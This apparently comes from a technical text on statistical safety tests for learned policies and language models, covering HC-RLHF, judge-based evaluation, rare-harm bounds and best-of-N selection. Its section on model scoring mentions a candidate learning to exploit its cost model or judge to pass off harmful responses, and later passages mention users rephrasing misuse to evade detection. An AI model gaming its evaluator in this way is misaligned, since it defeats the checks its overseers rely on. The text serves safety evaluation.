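A proxy can favor the worse policy. Suppose the company counts a problem as solved if the visitor doesn't contact support within a day. Page A solves 45% of problems and page B 55%, but A hides the contact link. Among visitors whose problem remains, 80% contact support after seeing B and only 30% after seeing A. The proxy therefore counts 83.5% of visits to A as successes and 64% of visits to B. "Always A" appears to raise the success rate by almost 0.10, but it actually lowers it by 0.05. The safety test correctly evaluates the proxy, so a larger log would only make the company more confident in the wrong policy.

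The company can check the proxy by measuring the real aim on a sample. If it asked about 540 randomly chosen logged visitors whether their problem was solved, and all of them answered, it would have just enough data for the same paired calculation to show that "always A" is worse. It could then use the survey answers as a second constraint.

Measures can also miss harm that comes later. The robot's daily return ignores the wear on its motors, so on any given day running looks better. Treating a whole year as one trajectory would include the wear but leave very few data points. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies the Seldonian inequality to the later effects of a classifier's decisions, which helps only if the user thought to measure those effects.

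### Auditing a safety test

An outside reviewer can find many of these problems by asking for a few records:

| Ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The dates of the split and of the final candidate | Somebody saw test outcomes before either date |
| A list of every test on the test split, including abandoned ones | Several tests with no correction to δ |
| The bound, baseline and δ, with the date of each choice | A choice made after the result |
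| The average weight, overall and by kind of visitor | An average far from 1 |
| The largest weights | A few records supply most of the estimate |
| Actions that the candidate takes but the old policy never took | Any such action, if the constraint limits a harm |
| The estimated gain for each month and each group | A trend, or a group that loses |

The reviewer can then measure the test's error rate by simulation:

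1. Build a simulator that resembles the log, with the same number of records, the same old policy and equally rare outcomes.
2. Set its outcomes so that a chosen candidate is very slightly unacceptable, for example with a true performance of 0.499 against a baseline of 0.5.
3. Generate 10,000 test splits, and run the company's own test code on each.
4. Count how often the candidate passes. At δ = 0.05, a rate above about 5.4% is unlikely to be chance.

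The candidate has to be close to the limit because even a faulty test rejects policies that are clearly bad. Suppose a programming error doubles the real failure rate of the paired test to 10%. With 1,000 visits, a candidate two percentage points worse than the current policy would pass only about 1.5% of the time, so the test would look sound. The check also needs many runs, because with only 200 the standard error of a 5% failure rate is 1.5 percentage points, and a true rate of 7% would be hard to detect. Cho and colleagues also checked their method in deliberately difficult settings, and it kept the error rate at the chosen level even with moderate sample sizes.

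To look for leaks, the reviewer has to run the whole procedure, including the data preparation. The reviewer can, for example, take the real log, redraw each action from its recorded probabilities and assign the logged returns at random. No policy can then beat the old one, so the paired test should accept a candidate in at most about 5% of runs. The leak from the country column would be obvious, because the pass rate would be near 98%.

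A simulation contains only the problems that someone builds into it. Adding drift or wrong probabilities shows how much the failure rate rises, but not whether the real log has hidden causes or what will change next year. To check whether the new policy is doing worse after the switch, the company can keep a random 10% of visitors on the old one. About 3,000 visits would then be just enough to show that the new policy is worse by 0.05, whatever the reason.

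## Applying the procedure to language models

A language model is a policy in which prompts are the situations and responses are the actions. A prompt and its response form a one-step trajectory. The test split is a set of prompts that the developer keeps out of training.

To try out "always A", the help-page company would have to show page A to real visitors, but a candidate language model can write 4,000 answers to the test prompts without any user seeing them. The safety test can score these answers directly, without importance weights, which can become enormous for long responses. A response is a series of *tokens* (words or parts of words), and if the candidate made every token of a 500-token answer 5% more likely than the old model did, the weight would be 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 40 billion.

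Direct testing is harder when the model does more than answer single prompts. In a longer conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so old prompts aren't enough to test the model. An agent that sends emails or edits files needs a simulated environment for testing, because its actions could do damage.

Trustworthy scores are now scarce. The help-page log records whether each visit solved the problem, but nobody has judged the candidate's new answers. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers often use another model instead.

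### HC-RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023, therefore trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harmfulness. It maximises the reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, from June 2025, adds a Seldonian safety test. The method, called HC-RLHF, works as follows:

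1. Train the reward model r on people's judgements of which response is more helpful, and the cost model C on their judgements of which is more harmful. If two responses have costs C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that people find the first more harmful is 1/(1 + e^(C₂ − C₁)).
2. Split the prompts into a training split and a test split of m prompts.
3. Train the candidate on the training split to maximise the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, subject to

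   (average cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

   where τ is the limit on the average cost.
4. Have the candidate answer each test prompt, and score the answers with C.
5. Compute the t-test upper bound C̄ + t × σ/√m, where C̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these scores. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ, and NSF otherwise.

The constraint in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. Its multiplier is

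K = 4t_B/√B + 2t/√m

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, and t_B and t are the t-test multipliers for samples of size B and m. The second term doubles the test's margin, as the 2019 regression algorithms did. The first allows for noise in the small batches used in training.

The first term is usually much larger. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and batches of 128 responses, K is about 0.5, while the multiplier in the safety test is 0.02. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and τ is 0, a candidate would pass the test with an average cost of −0.2, but the training target is −5. A candidate that meets the training constraint is therefore almost certain to pass.

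The algorithm as printed compares the bound with 0 instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but the test would be too lenient if τ were negative.

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only harmfulness, so a model that refused every request might pass the safety test. To protect helpfulness as well, a developer can add a second constraint and run a paired test on the old and new models' answers to the same prompts.

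### How HC-RLHF performed

The researchers trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge responses from the two versions of Llama3.2-3B:

| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
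| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall, prompts on eight sensitive subjects | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The lead in helpfulness is probably not due to chance. The lead in harmlessness is less certain, although Qwen2.5-3B showed a similar lead, 49% to 33%. The safety test can't have caused either lead, because it only accepts or rejects a finished model. A stricter cost limit would normally reduce helpfulness, so the lead in helpfulness probably comes from some other difference in training.

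To measure the failure rate, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 resampled training prompts, δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. No candidate exceeded the limit on a large held-out set, so the observed failure rate was zero, but 30 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%, which is the rate δ permits.

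In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama3.2-3B once with each method at each of five cost limits, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. This suggests that the pessimistic constraint helps, although the researchers acknowledge that single runs can't establish a failure rate. A developer could apply the same safety test to a model trained with Safe RLHF.

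### When a model does the scoring

The experiments used the same cost model to train the candidates, test them and measure their failure rate. They therefore can't show whether the cost model's scores match people's judgments of the candidates' responses. A candidate trained to achieve low costs may also learn to write harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. Testing on new prompts doesn't expose this problem, because the cost model makes the same mistake on them.

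Even the limit of 0 has no fixed meaning. The cost model in HC-RLHF learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost would leave its comparisons unchanged but could make an acceptable language model unacceptable. Safe RLHF helps to give zero a meaning by adding training terms that push costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so a developer should use human labels to choose the limit τ.

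Human labels can also correct for a judge's errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether the share of bad responses is below a limit. People label a small sample, which shows how often the judge flags harmful responses and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. Suppose these rates are 90% and 2%, and the developer allows 5% of responses to be harmful. At that limit, the judge would flag

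0.02 + (0.90 − 0.02) × 0.05 = 6.4%

of responses. The method therefore compares the share that the judge flags in a much larger sample with 6.4%, minus a margin that covers uncertainty about both samples.

The extra scores help when harm is common, but may not when it is rare. The table uses the same judge and normal approximations at δ = 0.05. The approximations are rough when there are few harmful responses.

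| Limit | True rate of harm | Human labels | Chance of passing with human labels alone | Chance with 10,000 judged responses as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 100 | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | 2% | 300 | 88% | 83% |

In the second row, false alarms outnumber the harmful responses the judge catches, so uncertainty about the false alarm rate outweighs the benefit of a larger sample. Feng and colleagues also found that the method beats human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. Their tests included responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on normal distributions.

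People need to label the candidate's own responses, because a judge's error rates measured on an older model's responses may be too low if the candidate has learned to exploit the judge.

### Rare and severe harms

A limit on average cost allows many ordinary responses to offset a few terrible ones. If ordinary responses have a cost of −5 and severely harmful ones a cost of 20, the average stays at or below 0 as long as no more than a fifth of responses are severely harmful. In the HC-RLHF experiments, the cost model still rated 1% to 3% of responses as harmful.

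A developer can limit the share of harmful responses instead. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing no harmful responses to n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to δ = 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. With 3,000 prompts and no harmful responses, the bound is about 0.1%.

| Prompts tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million responses a day |
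|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Each response also needs a reliable judgement, so human judges are rarely practical for the last two rows. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

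Testing each prompt once can also make unsafe prompts look safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that models that answered a request safely once often gave a harmful answer when sampled thousands of times.

Developers can try to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. These forecasts are useful for planning, but they can be too low, so they don't provide the valid upper bound that a safety test needs.

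Training can also target the worst responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. Its method, RAD, can give more weight to the highest costs. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 97% of responses as safe when RAD focused on the worst cases, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose that version of RAD in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25%, a small advantage. RAD's constraint rewards reductions at some cost levels without forbidding increases at others, so a model trained with it is a candidate that still needs a safety test.

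### When people change how they use the model

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The researchers point out that harmful requests may become more common and that people may rephrase them to avoid detection.

Suppose 1% of test prompts are attempts at misuse, and the model gives a harmful response to 5% of these and to no others. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. If attempts at misuse later make up 20% of prompts, the failure rate rises to 1%, although the model hasn't changed.

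A developer can test attempts at misuse separately and set a limit for them, so that the result doesn't depend on how common such attempts become. The result still depends on the kinds of attempts in the test, and people who want to misuse a model will look for others.

### Choosing N in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses, changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. A larger N raises the average score, but if the score is an imperfect measure of quality, real quality can peak and then fall.

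*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, from October 2026, uses a log to choose N. Each prompt in the log has one response and one real outcome, such as a customer's rating. The log has no outcomes for the other responses the model could have given, so this problem again requires importance weights.

The weight depends only on a response's rank. Let F be the probability that a new response to the same prompt scores no higher than the logged one. If ties are rare, the logged response has a weight of about

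N × F^(N−1)

With N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8, and one at the median has a weight of 0.06. The developer can estimate F by generating more responses and counting how many score lower. This is useful for companies that rent access to a model and can't see the probabilities of its responses.

The selection rule then has four steps:

1. For each logged prompt and each N on the list, compute a doubly robust estimate of the reward and subtract the corresponding estimate for N = 1.
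2. Average these differences over all the prompts.
3. Compute lower bounds that hold for every N at once, by simulating correlated errors as CSPI-MT does for cutoffs.
4. Choose the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is above zero. Otherwise, keep N = 1.

The developer can choose and test N on the same log, but the scoring model and the reward predictions have to come from other data.

The guarantee is asymptotic because the margin relies on a joint normal approximation for the averages and on estimated standard deviations. Both become accurate as the log grows while the list of N values stays fixed. But a large N concentrates the weight on very few records. In the experiments, a log of 3,973 prompts was equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted records at N = 256, so the normal approximation could be poor.

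The researchers tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three language models and two scoring models (OASST and Skywork). They allowed N to be any power of two from 1 to 256, and repeated each selection 100 times with a permitted failure rate of 5%. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with N = 1, in percentage points. "Harm" is the share of repetitions in which accuracy fell.

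| Model and scorer | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Harm | Highest lower bound | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | +4.2 | +4.5 | 0% | +4.0 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.5 | −0.1 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.5 | −0.8 | 73% | −0.2 | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | +23.7 | +22.9 | 0% | +20.6 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | +15.9 | +15.1 | 0% | +14.1 | 0% |
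| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | +3.1 | +2.9 | 0% | +2.2 | 0% |

Using lower bounds reduced the gain only slightly with the better scorer and prevented most of the harm with the worse one. But in the hardest case, where N = 1 was best, the rule still caused harm in 14% of repetitions, nearly three times the permitted rate. A likely reason is that when a model is usually right, a log can easily omit the few wrong answers that would have large weights. The same problem makes the t-test too lenient about rare harms.

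In that case, a version without reward predictions caused harm in only 1% of repetitions. Its gains elsewhere were much smaller, such as 0.4 points instead of 2.2 for Qwen3.5-4B with Skywork. Allowing N = 512 raised the main version's harm rate from 14% to 33%, so developers with small logs should keep the list short and the largest N modest.

In a synthetic problem with a misleading score, N = 8 was the best choice. The rule gained 0.067 out of a possible 0.071 and caused no harm in 300 runs. Always using N = 256 lost 0.388.

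For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check new answers, a developer can run each N on held-out prompts, check the answers, and use a bound that is valid for any sample size. The developer doesn't need the weights for this.

### Choosing the weight on harm

Best-of-N sampling can also take harm into account by scoring each response as r − λC, but λ is hard to guess. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that chooses λ using a small set of calibration prompts with several responses to each. For any λ, LARA gives more weight to responses with a high combined score and estimates the resulting average cost. This cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the λ at which it equals the user's limit.

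Like Conformal Policy Control, LARA aims for the limit with no margin for estimation error, so the true average cost could exceed the limit about half the time. A developer who needs a high-confidence guarantee can aim for a lower cost during calibration, then run the finished system on separate test prompts and apply the safety test to the results.

The experiments with HC-RLHF, the best-of-N rule and prompt editing with TAME all used small models and public or artificial problems. They show how to build such tests but are not evidence about how well the tests work for a large commercial system.
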